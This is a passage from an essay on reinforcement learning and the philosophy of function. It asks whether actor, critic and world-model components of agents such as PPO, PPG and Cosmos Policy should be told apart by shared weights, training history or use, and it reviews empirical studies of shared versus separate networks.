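- As a world model, it receives the current situation and the actions, and generates the future state and its value.
- As a value function, it receives everything except the value and generates the value.

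Half of each training batch consists of policy examples, and the other half is split equally between the world model and the value function. All the examples train the same weights.

The policy examples also include some of the world model's and the critic's work, because the network has to generate the future state and its value along with the actions. On 24 simulated kitchen tasks, the full version succeeded 67.1% of the time. Success fell to 62.5% when training left out the world-model examples, the value examples, and the value frame in the policy examples. It fell to 44.4% when the policy examples also left out the future state. Learning to predict the future state seems to be a large part of how this network learns to act.

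Which outputs can affect each other depends on how the researchers run the network. For direct control, the network denoises the actions, the future state and the value together, so a partly denoised value can affect a partly denoised action. The robot then uses the actions, and the software discards the rest. For planning, the network finishes denoising the actions first, then the future state, then the value, so the value estimate can't alter the actions it evaluates, although it can affect whether the robot carries them out.

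The researchers also used two copies of the network for planning. Their demonstrations mostly showed successful attempts, which made it hard for the network to predict failures, so they gathered 648 recordings of robots attempting the tasks under various controllers and trained the network further on them. This time, 90% of each batch went to the world model and value function, and only 10% to the policy. During this training, they could also change what the critic estimated by hiding frames from it. It learned the value of the future state if they hid the current situation and the actions, and the value of taking those actions in the current situation if they hid the future state instead.

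In the researchers' "dual deployment", the original checkpoint (a saved set of weights) proposes eight series of actions. The retrained checkpoint predicts where each would lead and how valuable that would be, and the robot carries out the series with the highest predicted value. With the version that valued future states, this method raised the average score on two difficult tasks by 12.5 points.

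The actor and the critic end up with separate weights, about two billion each. But the critic and the world model share a checkpoint, and each checkpoint can attempt all three jobs. One checkpoint is the actor because of how the researchers' software uses it.

Joint models of this kind had become common in robotics by late 2026. *HWAM* (Yang, Rong and colleagues, 2026) discusses at least four others, and the survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) treats a single shared model as an ordinary alternative to dividing the functions among several components. The controller in *HWAM* also uses masks to switch between functions, but keeps separate weights for video and actions.

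### Counting components by their weights

One simple rule for telling components apart is that each must have its own weights. Under this rule, the Procgen agent has one large component with two tiny ones attached, and Dreamer 4 has a huge transformer with small heads. The rule works better for MuZero, where g is a sizeable network with a recognizable role. It identifies no separate components in a single checkpoint of Cosmos Policy.

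Yet that checkpoint does three jobs, and an engineer can test each by measuring how often its actions succeed, how closely its predicted camera views match the real ones, and how well its value estimates track the outcomes. The network could be good at one of these jobs and poor at another.

Zhu explains how one network can be both a policy and a world model with a basic rule of probability:

p(action and next observation | history) = p(action | history) × p(next observation | history and action)

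The first factor on the right is a policy and the second is a world model. (Zhu also includes the agent's task, omitted here for simplicity.) For example, if a coin-flipping agent is on the middle square of the five-square game, the probability that it moves down and arrives on the lower square is 0.5 × 1, or 0.5. The probabilities of all such combinations are enough to work out both how the agent chooses and what its moves lead to. A network that learns them has therefore learned both the policy and the world model, even if no part of it is reserved for either. We can get either one by changing what the network receives and what it has to predict.

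A defender of the rule could reply that Cosmos Policy has one component with three uses. This is consistent, but it makes the number of components depend on how many copies of a file someone keeps. Suppose the researchers had copied the original checkpoint without retraining it, then used one copy to propose actions and the other to evaluate them. Under the rule, the actor and critic would then be separate components, even though every output would be the same. The copying would let someone retrain the critic without risk to the actor, but it wouldn't change the explanation of why the robot reached for the cup.

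The other two kinds of line can show boundaries that the weights don't. One example is the garment-folding controller in *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026), built for a robotics competition, where it placed first of 62 teams in simulation and second on real robots. Larchenko calls the policy "its own value function" because one network predicts both the robot's actions and the probability that the fold will succeed, which is used as the value estimate. The success head is very small, and its errors train the large network that the policy relies on, so the weight lines and training lines barely separate the critic from the actor.

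The success head, which acts as the critic, reads a token that can take in information only from the camera images. The robot's joint readings and the garment-type label come later in the sequence, where that token can't read them. Larchenko did this so that the value estimate couldn't rely on shortcuts in the joint readings. The part of the network that generates actions can read all of these tokens, including the one the success head reads. The critic's activations can therefore affect the robot's next movement, but the joint readings can affect the success estimate only through what the cameras show.

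## Sorting parts by what they were trained for and what they are used for

A map of this kind shows which parts of an agent can affect which others, but not what each part is for. People usually decide what something is for by its history or its present use, and these can differ. If a restaurant opens in an old fire station, the brass pole was installed so firefighters could get downstairs quickly, but the owners may use it only to hang coats.

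The trained function of a part of a neural network is what training shaped it to do, given the losses whose gradients reached it. Its use function is what the running system uses its output for. Either could be used to test whether a part belongs to the actor, the critic or the world model, and the two tests disagree surprisingly often.

### Functions that come from history

The idea that a thing's history gives it a function comes largely from the philosophy of biology. Biologists say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies, which seems to explain a trait by one of its own effects. In the 1980s, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander independently arrived at a solution, now called the selected effects theory. Stripes deterred flies in the past, so striped zebras left more offspring, which is partly why zebras have stripes today. A trait's function, on this theory, is the effect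 that led natural selection to favour it.

The theory also explains how a thing can fail to do its job. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, points out that having a function depends entirely on a trait's history, while being able to perform it depends on the trait's present state. A stopped heart therefore still has the function of pumping blood.

Not every history gives something a function. Suppose a laboratory hose leaks a poisonous gas that knocks out anyone who tries to mend it. The leak persists because it knocks people out, but that isn't its function. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, explains that the selected effects theory avoids such cases by requiring selection, and the leak was never selected over an alternative.

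Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, applies the same idea to neural networks. Training preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies those that have the wrong ones. A combination that lasts is therefore there because of its effects, and on Butlin's account producing those effects is its function. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) makes a similar case for language models, but notes that changes to the weights in training are directed towards lowering the loss, whereas genetic mutations are random.

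There is some reason to think the randomness matters little. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) counts this kind of training as selection acting on a network's weights, and compares it to breeding domestic animals, where people also control the variation. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) compared ordinary training with a method that makes random changes to the weights and selects among them by their effect on the loss. Averaged over many runs, the random method produced roughly the same weights as ordinary training, with some discrepancy in the largest ones.

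A harder problem is that selection seems to need competition. In Garson's version of the theory, a trait's function is an activity that helped it reproduce or persist more than others in a population whose members affect one another's chances of doing so. Some connections in the brain compete like this. If a newborn kitten has one eye covered for months, most cells in its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye. Kittens raised in complete darkness keep cells that respond to both eyes, so disuse alone doesn't explain why the covered eye loses its connections.

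Garson contrasts this with neural construction, in which the brain grows or strengthens connections as it needs them, without necessarily eliminating others. Ordinary training looks more like construction. For example, training changes the values of the Procgen agent's 626,256 weights but removes none of them.

There are several ways around this problem. An agent's actions do compete, because their probabilities add up to 1, so making one more likely makes the others less likely. Garson accepts that trial-and-error learning creates functions, which would cover an actor's habits, though not obviously a critic's estimates. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, whom Butlin follows, counts learning from feedback as a source of functions, alongside natural selection.

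Another option is Millikan's distinction between direct and derived functions. A chameleon in a strange place might produce a colour pattern that no chameleon has ever had. Selection favoured the skin mechanism that produces such patterns, so the new pattern derives its function of camouflage from that mechanism. Engineers similarly choose a training procedure because it reduces certain errors, and the weights it produces could derive their functions from it. This account seems to fit networks best, since it doesn't require weights to compete and it ties a part's function to the losses that trained it.

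### Two objectives for the same weights

Suppose a shared trunk contains two weights, and after some play the gradient of the policy loss is (2, −1) and the gradient of the value loss is (−2, 4). Training moves weights against the gradient, so the policy loss alone would lower the first weight and raise the second, while the value loss alone would do the reverse.

The cosine of the angle between the gradients measures how much they conflict. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Here it is:

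(2 × −2 + −1 × 4) / (√5 × √20) = −8 / 10 = −0.8

If the value loss counts for half as much as the policy loss, the combined gradient is:

(2, −1) + 0.5 × (−2, 4) = (1, 1)

With a step size of 0.1, both weights go down by 0.1. Multiplying each gradient by the change in the weights gives the approximate effect on each loss:

| Loss used for the step | Change in the two weights | Change in policy loss | Change in value loss |
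|---|---|---|---|
| Policy loss only | −0.2, +0.1 | −0.5 | +0.8 |
| Half the value loss only | +0.1, −0.2 | +0.4 | −1.0 |
| Both together | −0.1, −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The combined step improves both objectives a little but follows neither. The first weight moved in the direction the actor's loss favoured and the second in the direction the critic's loss favoured, but this is weak grounds for assigning the first to the actor and the second to the critic. The first weight would have fallen twice as far without the value loss, and the pattern may reverse after the next stretch of play. The pattern also depends on how much the value loss counts. The second weight wouldn't have moved if the value loss had counted for a quarter, and the first wouldn't have moved if it had counted in full.

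Training repeats such steps many times, so the trunk's weights end up with a joint history. One could say the trunk has a single function, lowering the weighted sum of the losses, or two functions that sometimes conflict. Garson allows one trait to have conflicting functions. For example, evolution may have given the brain's reward system the function of pursuing food and sex, while an addict's experience gives it the function of pursuing cocaine. But those functions come from separate processes, whereas a single process trains the trunk. Whether the trunk has one function or two, trained function doesn't divide it between the actor and the critic.

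Sorting parts by what they were trained for does separate the heads, because only one loss trains each of them. The critic's estimates still influence how the policy head learns, because they are used to compute the advantage. But this also happens when the actor and critic are separate networks, as *A Reinforcement Learning Method to Navigate SMEFT Operator Space* (2026) notes about an agent that selects terms for a theory in particle physics. If that influence gave the heads a joint training history, two networks that share no weights would have one too.

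A stop-gradient can also limit the trunk to one training objective. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, documents a setting, off by default, that trains the shared weights on the policy loss alone. With this setting on, the trunk still helps estimate value, although it was never trained to do so.

### Phasic policy gradient and its spare value head

Researchers at OpenAI introduced *Phasic Policy Gradient* (PPG) in 2020 to keep policy and value training from interfering with each other while still letting the policy benefit from what is learned in value training. It normally uses two networks. The policy network has a trunk, a policy head and an extra value head, which the paper calls auxiliary. The value network is separate and supplies the estimates used to correct the policy. Training alternates between a policy phase and an auxiliary phase.

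The policy phase has 32 rounds. In each one, the agent plays 256 steps in each of 256 copies of a game, or 65,536 steps in all. The program computes the advantage of each action and a target for the value of each situation, then goes through the data once to train each network. The policy network maximizes the usual PPO objective:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

A is the advantage, and ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any above 1.2 with 1.2. If an action had a probability of 0.5 and turned out better than expected, the objective therefore gives no further credit for raising its probability beyond 0.6. There is also a small bonus for keeping the policy random. The value network minimizes half the squared error of its estimate:

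½(V(s) − target)²

By the end of the phase, the program has stored about 2.1 million situations and their value targets. In the auxiliary phase, it goes through them six times and trains the policy network on a different loss:

½(V_aux(s) − target)² + KL(old policy, new policy)

The first term trains the auxiliary head to predict value, and its gradient also flows into the policy network's trunk. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved since the phase began. If the old policy split 50–50 between two moves, the divergence is 0 if the new policy does the same, about 0.02 if it splits 60–40, and about 0.51 if it splits 90–10. The trunk can therefore change to help predict value, as long as the agent keeps choosing much the same moves.

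The program also trains the value network further on the stored data, although the researchers found that it could do this extra training in the policy phase instead. Then a new policy phase begins. A full run of 100 million steps has fewer than 50 of these cycles.

The policy network's trunk was still trained on both kinds of loss, the policy loss in one phase and a value loss in the other, while the value network was trained only on value loss.

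The auxiliary head looks just like a critic when judged by its training, since it learns to predict the same targets as the value network. But the program never uses its estimates to compute an advantage. The head is there to improve the features that the policy uses, and the paper states that "it has no other purpose in PPG".

A critic corrects an actor by making an action more or less likely according to how well it turned out. The auxiliary head does not correct the actor in this sense, although its errors change the actor's trunk. If the head overestimates a situation, training adjusts the network to lower the estimate, and the divergence term penalizes any resulting change in the agent's moves. Training the head helps the actor indirectly, by improving the trunk, and the head is not used when the agent acts.

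PPG also has a single-network version, which needs about half as many weights and performed almost as well. In the policy phase, a stop-gradient between the trunk and the value head keeps the value error from training the trunk. In the auxiliary phase, the stop-gradient is removed, so the value error trains the whole network. The only value head in this version both supplies estimates for the advantage and helps train the trunk, so that head counts as a critic on either test.

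*Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Moon, Lee and Song, 2022) presents a related method with one trunk. In the policy phase, a penalty limits changes to the value estimates while the policy is updated. In the auxiliary phase, a penalty limits changes to the policy while the value estimates are updated. One version has a third head, which receives two situations and an action and is trained to classify whether the action led from the first situation to the second. Its training examples include real transitions, transitions with a false outcome and transitions with a false action.

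To do this well, the third head has to learn something about how the game works, so it was trained for something close to a world model's job. But it isn't used as a world model, because the agent never uses it to predict what will happen next. Moon and colleagues added it only to improve what the rest of the network learns.

### When an estimate counts as a critic's

If parts are sorted by use, a critic is whatever supplies the value estimate that corrects the actor or ranks plans, and a world model is whatever the agent queries for predictions. Researchers in reinforcement learning already sort some methods this way. In their standard textbook, which the teaching slides *Being Actor-Critic* quote, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto do not call a method "actor-critic" even though it learns a value function, because that function is "used only as a baseline, not as a critic".

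Suppose the coin-flipping agent in the five-square game moves down twice from the middle square and wins. Its return, the discounted total of the rewards it received, is 0.9. A method that uses the value function only as a baseline subtracts the estimate for the middle square, 0.378, which gives the first move an advantage of 0.522. The actor-critic update instead replaces the rewards after the first move with the estimate for the lower square, which gave 0.225. This is called bootstrapping. If the estimate for the lower square were wrongly 0.1, the actor-critic result would be −0.288 and the agent would learn to avoid a good move, while the baseline method would still give 0.522. Sutton and Barto distinguish the two methods by bootstrapping because it lets errors in the value function bias what the agent learns.

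Some papers use "critic" more broadly. *A Reinforcement Learning Method to Navigate SMEFT Operator Space* calls its value function a critic, although it influences the actor only as a baseline. This broader usage seems reasonable, because a baseline still helps to correct the actor. If the term excluded value functions used only as baselines, editing the line of code that computes the advantage could turn a critic into a non-critic without changing the network.

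### Losing a critic without changing a weight

A much larger change in use happens when training ends. If a PPO agent is released to play with all learning stopped, nothing uses its value estimates any more. By use function, the agent has lost its critic, even though its weights haven't changed.

In some systems, the critic can't be used after training because its input is no longer available. *EVOL* (2026) describes an agent that recommends the order in which a student should study a set of topics. The agent trains with a simulated student, and its critic receives that student's changing mastery of the topics at each step. A real tutoring system can't observe how a student's mastery will change before the student has practised, so the actor uses only the student's initial mastery and the steps planned so far. After training, the actor produces the whole study plan on its own.

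In other cases, engineers can use the critic for a new purpose. PPO is also a common way to train language models, where the text so far is the situation and the next token (a word or part of a word) is the action. According to *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023), most people who trained such models discarded the value network afterwards. Liu, Cohen and colleagues, who wrote the paper, kept it and used it to search through possible continuations.

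Their program builds a tree of continuations before it chooses each token. It repeatedly follows a path through the tree, favouring tokens that have led to high value estimates and tokens that have high probability under the policy but that it has rarely tried. When the program reaches an unexplored text, the value network scores that text, and the program uses the score to update its estimates for every step on the path. After a fixed number of these passes, it chooses a token according to how often it tried each one.

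In one example, the task was to continue "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one" in a positive tone. The policy's most likely next word was "bad", but after the search it was "person". Across many prompts, searching raised the success rate by 34 percentage points for a positive tone and by 26 points for a negative one.

The value network was a critic during training because it corrected the policy. It would have gone unused in ordinary deployment, but the search made it a critic again by using it to rank continuations. The search didn't need a learned world model because the result of adding a token to a text is already known.

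The two tests sort the parts of these agents as follows:

| Part | Losses that trained it | Use during training | Use after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO trunk | Policy and value | Feeds both heads | Feeds the policy head |
| PPO value head | Value | Corrects the actor | None |
| PPG policy trunk | Policy and value | Feeds both of its heads | Feeds the policy head |
| PPG auxiliary head | Value | Improves the trunk's features | None |
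| PPG value network | Value | Corrects the actor | None |
| Value network of Liu and colleagues | Value | Corrects the actor | Ranks continuations |

An agent can also use its world model only some of the time. MuZero uses its model when it searches but not when it plays directly from its policy output.

Removing the critic after training doesn't undo what value training did to the shared trunk. If training on the value error led the trunk to encode where the enemies are, the policy head can still use that information after the value estimates are no longer used. The deployed agent's moves therefore still depend on its having been trained with a critic.

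### Does use belong to the network?

One objection to sorting parts by use is that use depends on the surrounding program. Two identical networks could differ in whether they contain a critic only because one program uses the value output and the other doesn't.

This is true, but roles generally depend on surroundings. A brick is a doorstop only if it is holding a door. Many philosophers also appeal to use when they explain what a mental state represents. According to the encyclopedia entry *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in these theories a representation's content depends on the functions of the systems that use or produce it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) describes them as requiring both the right history of selection and the right downstream use.

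The objection also assumes that the network is the whole agent. The code that samples moves and computes the advantage is part of the agent too, and without it the network would neither act nor learn. How the value output is used is therefore a fact about the agent, even if it isn't a fact about the network alone.

Garson argues that functions can help explain mental representation only if they don't depend on what people think, because otherwise the explanation would be circular. Use function meets this condition. Engineers decide how to write the program, but once it is running, what they call the value estimate doesn't affect whether it enters a calculation.

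The definition still leaves some cases borderline. Suppose a deployed robot's value estimates appear on a screen, and a technician stops the robot whenever they drop sharply. The estimates affect what the robot does, but they don't correct its policy or rank its plans, and the technician isn't part of the robot. If software stops the robot instead, the value head looks more like a critic, since the agent is in effect using it to choose between continuing and stopping.

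### Can something so fleeting be part of a mind?

A second worry is that a part's use changes too easily. If a desire depended on how the critic is used, engineers could remove it by switching off training and restore it by switching training back on, and mental states don't normally seem to come and go that way.

A part can keep its role while it isn't being used. PPG's critic doesn't correct anything while the agent is playing a round, but the program is set up to use its estimates when the round is over. Similarly, Juan the dancer keeps his desire for a smile while he sleeps. This reasoning covers pauses in a training run, but not an agent whose training code is gone, because nothing in that agent would use the estimates under any ordinary circumstances.

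A more permanent way to sort parts could be by the function they were trained for. Butlin argues that systems frozen after training are still agents because past learning still explains their outputs. A value head could likewise keep the function of estimating value after its last use, just as a stopped heart keeps the function of pumping blood. On Butlin's account, however, parts can have functions but goals belong to whole systems, because it is the whole system that interacts with the environment.

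Relying on training history also has drawbacks. Butlin accepts that a perfect replica of a person, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. By the same reasoning, a value head whose randomly generated weights happened to work would have no trained function, even if it corrected an actor as well as any trained critic. PPG's auxiliary head and its value network also have the same immediate task by this standard, because both were trained to predict value, although only the value network ever corrected the policy.

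It may be better to accept that the change at deployment is real. Suppose an agent has learned to collect keys in a game, and the keys then stop bringing reward. If the agent is still training, the critic's estimates will fall and the agent will probably stop collecting keys. If it can no longer learn, it will keep collecting them for as long as it runs. A theory that ties desire to learning gives good reason to treat these two agents differently, even if their weights were identical when the reward stopped. An action-based theory gives less reason to, since at that moment both were equally disposed to collect keys.

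## Comparing shared networks with separated ones

The losses that train a shared trunk don't divide it between the actor and the critic, and neither do the uses of its output. Another approach is to give each function its own trunk and measure what each one learns. If the two trunks learned much the same things, there would be little reason to look for two components inside a shared one. Garcin and colleagues ran detailed experiments of this kind and found that the trunks learn quite different things. It is less clear what this implies about a trunk that serves both functions.

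### What each trunk learns alone

Garcin and colleagues trained three kinds of agent on the 16 Procgen games: PPO, PPG and the related method by Moon and colleagues. They trained each kind with a shared trunk and with separate ones, using 200 levels of each game and 25 million steps of play. They also compared the actor's and critic's trunks in four continuous-control tasks, where each action is a set of quantities such as forces. In these tasks, an irrelevant video plays over the picture.

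Their comparison relies on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The sum runs over every pair of values that X and Y can take. If X and Y are independent, p(x, y) equals p(x) times p(y), so every logarithm is zero. Suppose an agent plays four levels equally often. With logarithms to base 2, features that identify the level exactly carry 2 bits of information about it, and features that narrow it down to two carry 1 bit.

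The features here are the activations that a trunk passes to its head. Call them Z, and call the features one step later Z′. L is the level, A is the action the agent took between the two steps, and V is the discounted reward it actually went on to collect. Garcin and colleagues estimated four quantities from 4,096 moments of play recorded at the end of training. For PPO, the separate trunks differed from the shared one as follows:

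| What the features carry information about | Formula | Actor's own trunk | Critic's own trunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which level the agent is playing | I(Z; L) | −20% | +35% |
| How much reward is coming | I(Z; V) | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent just took | I((Z, Z′); A) | +23% | −48% |
| Which moments follow one another | I(Z; Z′) | −96% | +324% |

With separate trunks, the actor's and critic's features changed in opposite directions on every measure except value. The actor's features became more closely tied to the agent's actions and lost almost all connection from one moment to the next. The critic's features became much more predictable from one moment to the next, but less informative about the agent's actions.

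The first row bears on how well an agent copes with new levels. Garcin and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much better an agent scores, on average, on its n training levels than on the game's full range of levels:

gap ≤ √(2D² × I(Z; L) / n)

Here Z is the actor's features, and D is twice the largest magnitude that a situation's value can have. If values stay between -10 and 10 and there are 200 training levels, the limit is 2 × √I(Z; L), with the information measured in natural logarithms. One unit of information about the level therefore allows a gap of up to 2 points. Cutting the information by 20% lowers this limit only modestly, to about 1.8, and the actual gap could be far below the limit in both cases.

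The last row does not show that the critic contains a world model. A feature that recorded only the background colour would also link successive moments if each level kept the same background throughout, but it would not predict what any action does. The critic's features also carry less information about actions than the shared trunk's do, whereas one would expect a world model's features to carry more.

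### An inspector on an assembly line

Garcin and colleagues illustrate the split with a hypothetical task in which an agent inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent sees the specifications, the parts on the line and which part it is inspecting. It accepts or rejects that part, then moves on to the next. A correct decision earns a higher reward than a mistake. The task ends after the last part, or earlier if the agent accepts a defective one.

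For example, suppose a correct decision gives a reward of 1 and a mistake gives 0, later rewards count in full, half of all parts are defective, and there are four parts on the line. The best policy makes no mistakes, so the value of a situation under it is the number of parts left, including the current one.

Garcin and colleagues call a representation optimal if it allows the lowest possible loss and has as few distinct states as possible. In this example, the actor's has two states and the critic's has four:

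| Situation | Actor's ideal representation | Critic's ideal representation |
|---|---|---|
| Good part, four left | Accept | 4 |
| Defective part, four left | Reject | 4 |
| Good part, one left | Accept | 1 |
| Defective part, one left | Reject | 1 |

The best policy cannot use the critic's representation, which is the same for good and defective parts. An agent that knew only how many parts were left would do best to reject every part, since accepting a defective one would end the game. It would earn 2 on average, while a perfect inspector earns 4. If defects were rare, it would do better to accept some parts, but it would still make mistakes. The critic cannot use the actor's representation either, because "accept" doesn't indicate how many parts are left.

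The example also reproduces most of the pattern in the experiments. In the critic's representation, 4 is followed by 3, while in the actor's, knowing that the current part is good doesn't help predict the next one. You can infer the agent's action from the actor's states but not from the critic's change from 4 to 3, which is compatible with either action. If some levels have longer lines, the highest values occur only in those levels, so the critic's representation helps identify the level.

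Raileanu and Fergus (2021) pointed out a similar case in a real game, Ninja from Procgen, in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent earns 10 points for reaching a goal that is always to its right. Two levels can begin with the same arrangement of platforms and bombs against different backgrounds. In one such pair, the right opening move is the same, but a PPO agent needed 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. With a discount factor of 0.999, the opening screens have values of about 9.76 and 9.51. A critic can predict this difference from the opening screen only by recognizing the level, for example by learning that black backgrounds go with higher values. Features learned this way would be useless on a new level and could mislead an actor that shared them.

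However, the two representations in the assembly-line example are incompatible only because each has to be as small as possible. A trunk with eight states, one for each combination of accept or reject with the number of parts left, would serve both functions perfectly. Garcin and colleagues say that a shared trunk generally can't be optimal for both the actor and the critic. That is true here by their definition, because eight states are more than either function needs alone. But using the eight-state trunk would not make decisions or estimates worse. Using a trunk too small to hold everything both functions need would make them worse, and experiments are needed to find out whether real trunks are too small.

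### Separate networks that still affect each other

In separated PPO, the actor's trunk carried 37% more information about value than the shared trunk, even though the value error trains the shared trunk and never trains the actor's. Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. Training on the critic's advantage estimates might have led the actor's trunk to extract value information from the screen. Or the estimates might have changed how the agent played, so that the screens it saw contained more of this information.

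To find out which, Garcin and colleagues estimated what fraction of the value information on the screen each trunk's features retained. The shared trunk retained 89.3% and the separate actor's trunk 90.1%, a difference well within the margin of error. So the actor's trunk was no better at extracting the information, and the screens themselves had changed.

They also found that changing the critic's training changed what the agent saw. When they gave the critic an extra objective that arranges its features by differences in value, the screens usually contained more information about value. When they trained the critic to predict the game's dynamics, the screens usually contained more information about the agent's actions. The critic's influence on what the agents saw generally made them play worse. In one case, adding an objective for the actor, which had made little difference by itself,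 seemed to cancel the harm and sharply improved the agent's scores.

An actor and critic with separate weights still affect each other during training. The critic's estimates affect the policy, the policy determines which situations the agent gets into, and both networks train on those situations. Someone who splits a network in two to study the actor "without the critic" still has an actor that the critic helped shape.

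The same method allows a fairer comparison of the actor and critic, because both trunks receive the same screens. In separated PPO, the actor's features retained 52.3% of the available information about the level, and the critic's retained 88.4%. For value, the figures were 90.1% and 93.7%, too close to tell apart, even though the actor had never trained to predict value. Information about value in a trunk is therefore poor evidence that the trunk is a critic or contains one.

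A trunk's training signal also seems to matter more than which component the trunk belongs to. In separated PPG, where value errors also train the actor's trunk, the actor's features retained 75.5% of the information about the level and the critic's retained 81.6%. That gap is about 6 percentage points, compared with 36 in separated PPO.

### When sharing helps and when it hurts

Evidence is mixed on whether separate networks play better than shared ones, even if the actor and critic need different things. A prominent early success for sharing was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. In DeepMind's tests, combining the policy and value networks made the program slightly worse at predicting moves, but improved its value estimates and raised its playing strength by about 600 Elo points. A player with a 600-point advantage should score about 97% of the available points.

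Sharing can also cause interference, where training for one function harms the other. Aitchison and Sweetser (2022), in *DNA*, demonstrated this with a toy problem in which networks learned two curves, sin(5x) and cos(5x), from noisy examples. They increased the noise on the sine while keeping the noise on the cosine fixed. The estimates of the cosine eventually got worse as well when one network learned both curves, but not when two networks with the same total number of weights learned them separately. The effect did not appear in shallower networks, so sharing does not always cause interference.

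In actor-critic agents, the policy is the noisier task. Aitchison and Sweetser compared the length of the random error in each gradient with the length of the true gradient:

σ = √(tr(Σ) / |G|²)

The noise in the gradient from a single example, relative to the length of the true gradient, is σ = √tr(Σ)/|G|, where G is the true gradient and tr(Σ) is the total variance of the single-example gradient. At the end of training on three Atari games, σ averaged 220.5 for the policy, 12.6 times the average of 17.5 for the value function. Averaging over a batch of examples divides σ by the square root of the batch size. With 512 examples, the noise would be almost ten times as long as the true policy gradient, but only about 0.8 times as long as the true value gradient. In a shared trunk, the policy's noise can therefore disrupt what the critic is learning.

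Aitchison and Sweetser's own agent has separate networks for the actor and critic, each with its own training settings. It clearly outscored a PPO agent with about as many weights on five other Atari games. The actor is not completely isolated, though, because in an extra phase of training its network learns to reproduce the critic's estimates while keeping its policy much the same. The agent did worse without this phase, so the actor apparently benefits from some of what the critic learns.

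Training the critic can also interfere with the actor. Raileanu and Fergus built an agent with separate networks and an extra head on the actor's network that predicts advantages, which they expected to depend less than values on the length of a level. On a scale where ordinary PPO scores 100, the agent scored 131 on its training levels and 162 on new ones. PPG, which trains the actor's trunk on value errors, did better on training levels (145) but worse on new ones (152). In tests on four games, the agent also did worse when the extra head predicted values instead of advantages, or when a single network did everything.

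This fits the idea that training on value errors makes a trunk more likely to memorize levels. Even so, PPG did much better than PPO on new levels. Garcin and colleagues found that training the actor's trunk on value errors helps if each round uses a large and varied batch of situations, as PPG does. Their explanation is that varied data favours patterns that hold across levels, such as the value of being close to a goal, over the peculiarities of one level.

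Whether sharing helps can also depend on how frequent the rewards are. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, studied PPO agents whose play collapsed during training. In the worst cases, nearly all the units in the actor's last hidden layer stopped responding, and the agent chose its moves with the same near-uniform probabilities in every situation. Sharing a trunk with the critic reduced such collapses in Phoenix and NameThisGame, two Atari games with frequent rewards. In Gravitar, where rewards are rare, the critic's features deteriorated when the trunk was shared, and the actor's deteriorated along with them.

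Those games differ in many other ways, so Moalla and colleagues also changed the rewards within one game, Phoenix. When they hid each reward with a probability of 90%, sharing went from helpful to harmful. This is good evidence that the rewards made the difference. It also means you can't tell from an agent's architecture alone whether its critic will help or harm its actor. Moalla and colleagues warn that the rule may not hold between very different kinds of task.

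An actor and critic can share some layers of a network and keep the rest separate. A 2024 conference paper by Nafi, Ali and Hsu, *Analyzing the Sensitivity to Policy-Value Decoupling in Deep Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, compared four designs in which the two shared all 15 convolutional layers, the first ten, the first five or none. On new Procgen levels, sharing ten layers gave the best average over the middle half of the scores, a measure that limits the effect of extreme results. Complete separation had a slightly higher average over all scores, but took up to twice as long to train. Sharing five layers was worse than sharing ten.

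Nafi and colleagues suggest that early layers detect edges and parts of objects, which the actor and critic can both use, and that the two need different features only in later layers. Plunder, a game of firing cannonballs at pirate ships, was an exception where only complete separation worked. Its countdown bar is very informative about value, and the actor in the partly shared network seemed to focus too much on it. But the fully separate design also had an advantage head and trained its two networks in turn, so separation may not be the only reason it succeeded.

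### Two conflicting results on Procgen

In 2020, *Phasic Policy Gradient* reported that sharing between the policy and the value function is "critical" on Procgen. Its appendix compares ordinary PPO with a version that has two separate networks, over 100 million steps. Raileanu and Fergus say the separated version trains drastically worse and shows no sign of progress in many games. But Garcin and colleagues found that separated PPO beat shared PPO on both training levels and new ones.

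Garcin and colleagues cite both earlier papers as evidence that full separation improves performance. But in the successful agents from those papers, the actor's network had an extra head that predicted value in PPG and advantage in Raileanu and Fergus's agent. Raileanu and Fergus say that training two networks is not enough, because the policy gradients are too noisy for the actor to learn useful features from them alone.

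The training schedule most likely explains the conflict. Garcin and colleagues trained both functions of their shared PPO agent with three passes over each batch of play. In their separated agent, they trained the actor with one pass and the critic with nine. *Phasic Policy Gradient* found that one pass is close to ideal for the policy and that the value function benefits from many more, but its appendix doesn't give the schedule for its separated agent. If both networks had PPO's usual three passes, that agent's critic trained only a third as much on each batch as Garcin and colleagues' separated critic. Garcin and colleagues' agents also played for only a quarter as many steps, so the schedule may not fully explain the conflict.

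The schedule also complicates Garcin and colleagues' most striking performance result, in which a separated agent outscored a shared one that had four times as many weights. The result rules out the explanation that two networks do better because they are bigger, but it doesn't show that the actor and critic benefited from different features, since they may have benefited from different amounts of training.

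A conventional shared network can't easily offer that flexibility. But the single-network version of PPG, which trains its trunk on the two errors in separate phases, does almost as well as two networks. Most of the harm from sharing in PPO therefore seems to come from training the trunk on both errors at the same time. If the actor and critic were unable to use the same features, changing the timing would not have helped so much.

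### Adding rewards to a world model

There is less evidence about sharing with a world model. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a model with 350 million weights, similar to Dreamer 4, to predict video from 200 simulated control tasks. They then trained one copy further on video prediction alone and another on both video and reward prediction. In the second copy, the reward error also trained the part of the network that predicts what happens next.

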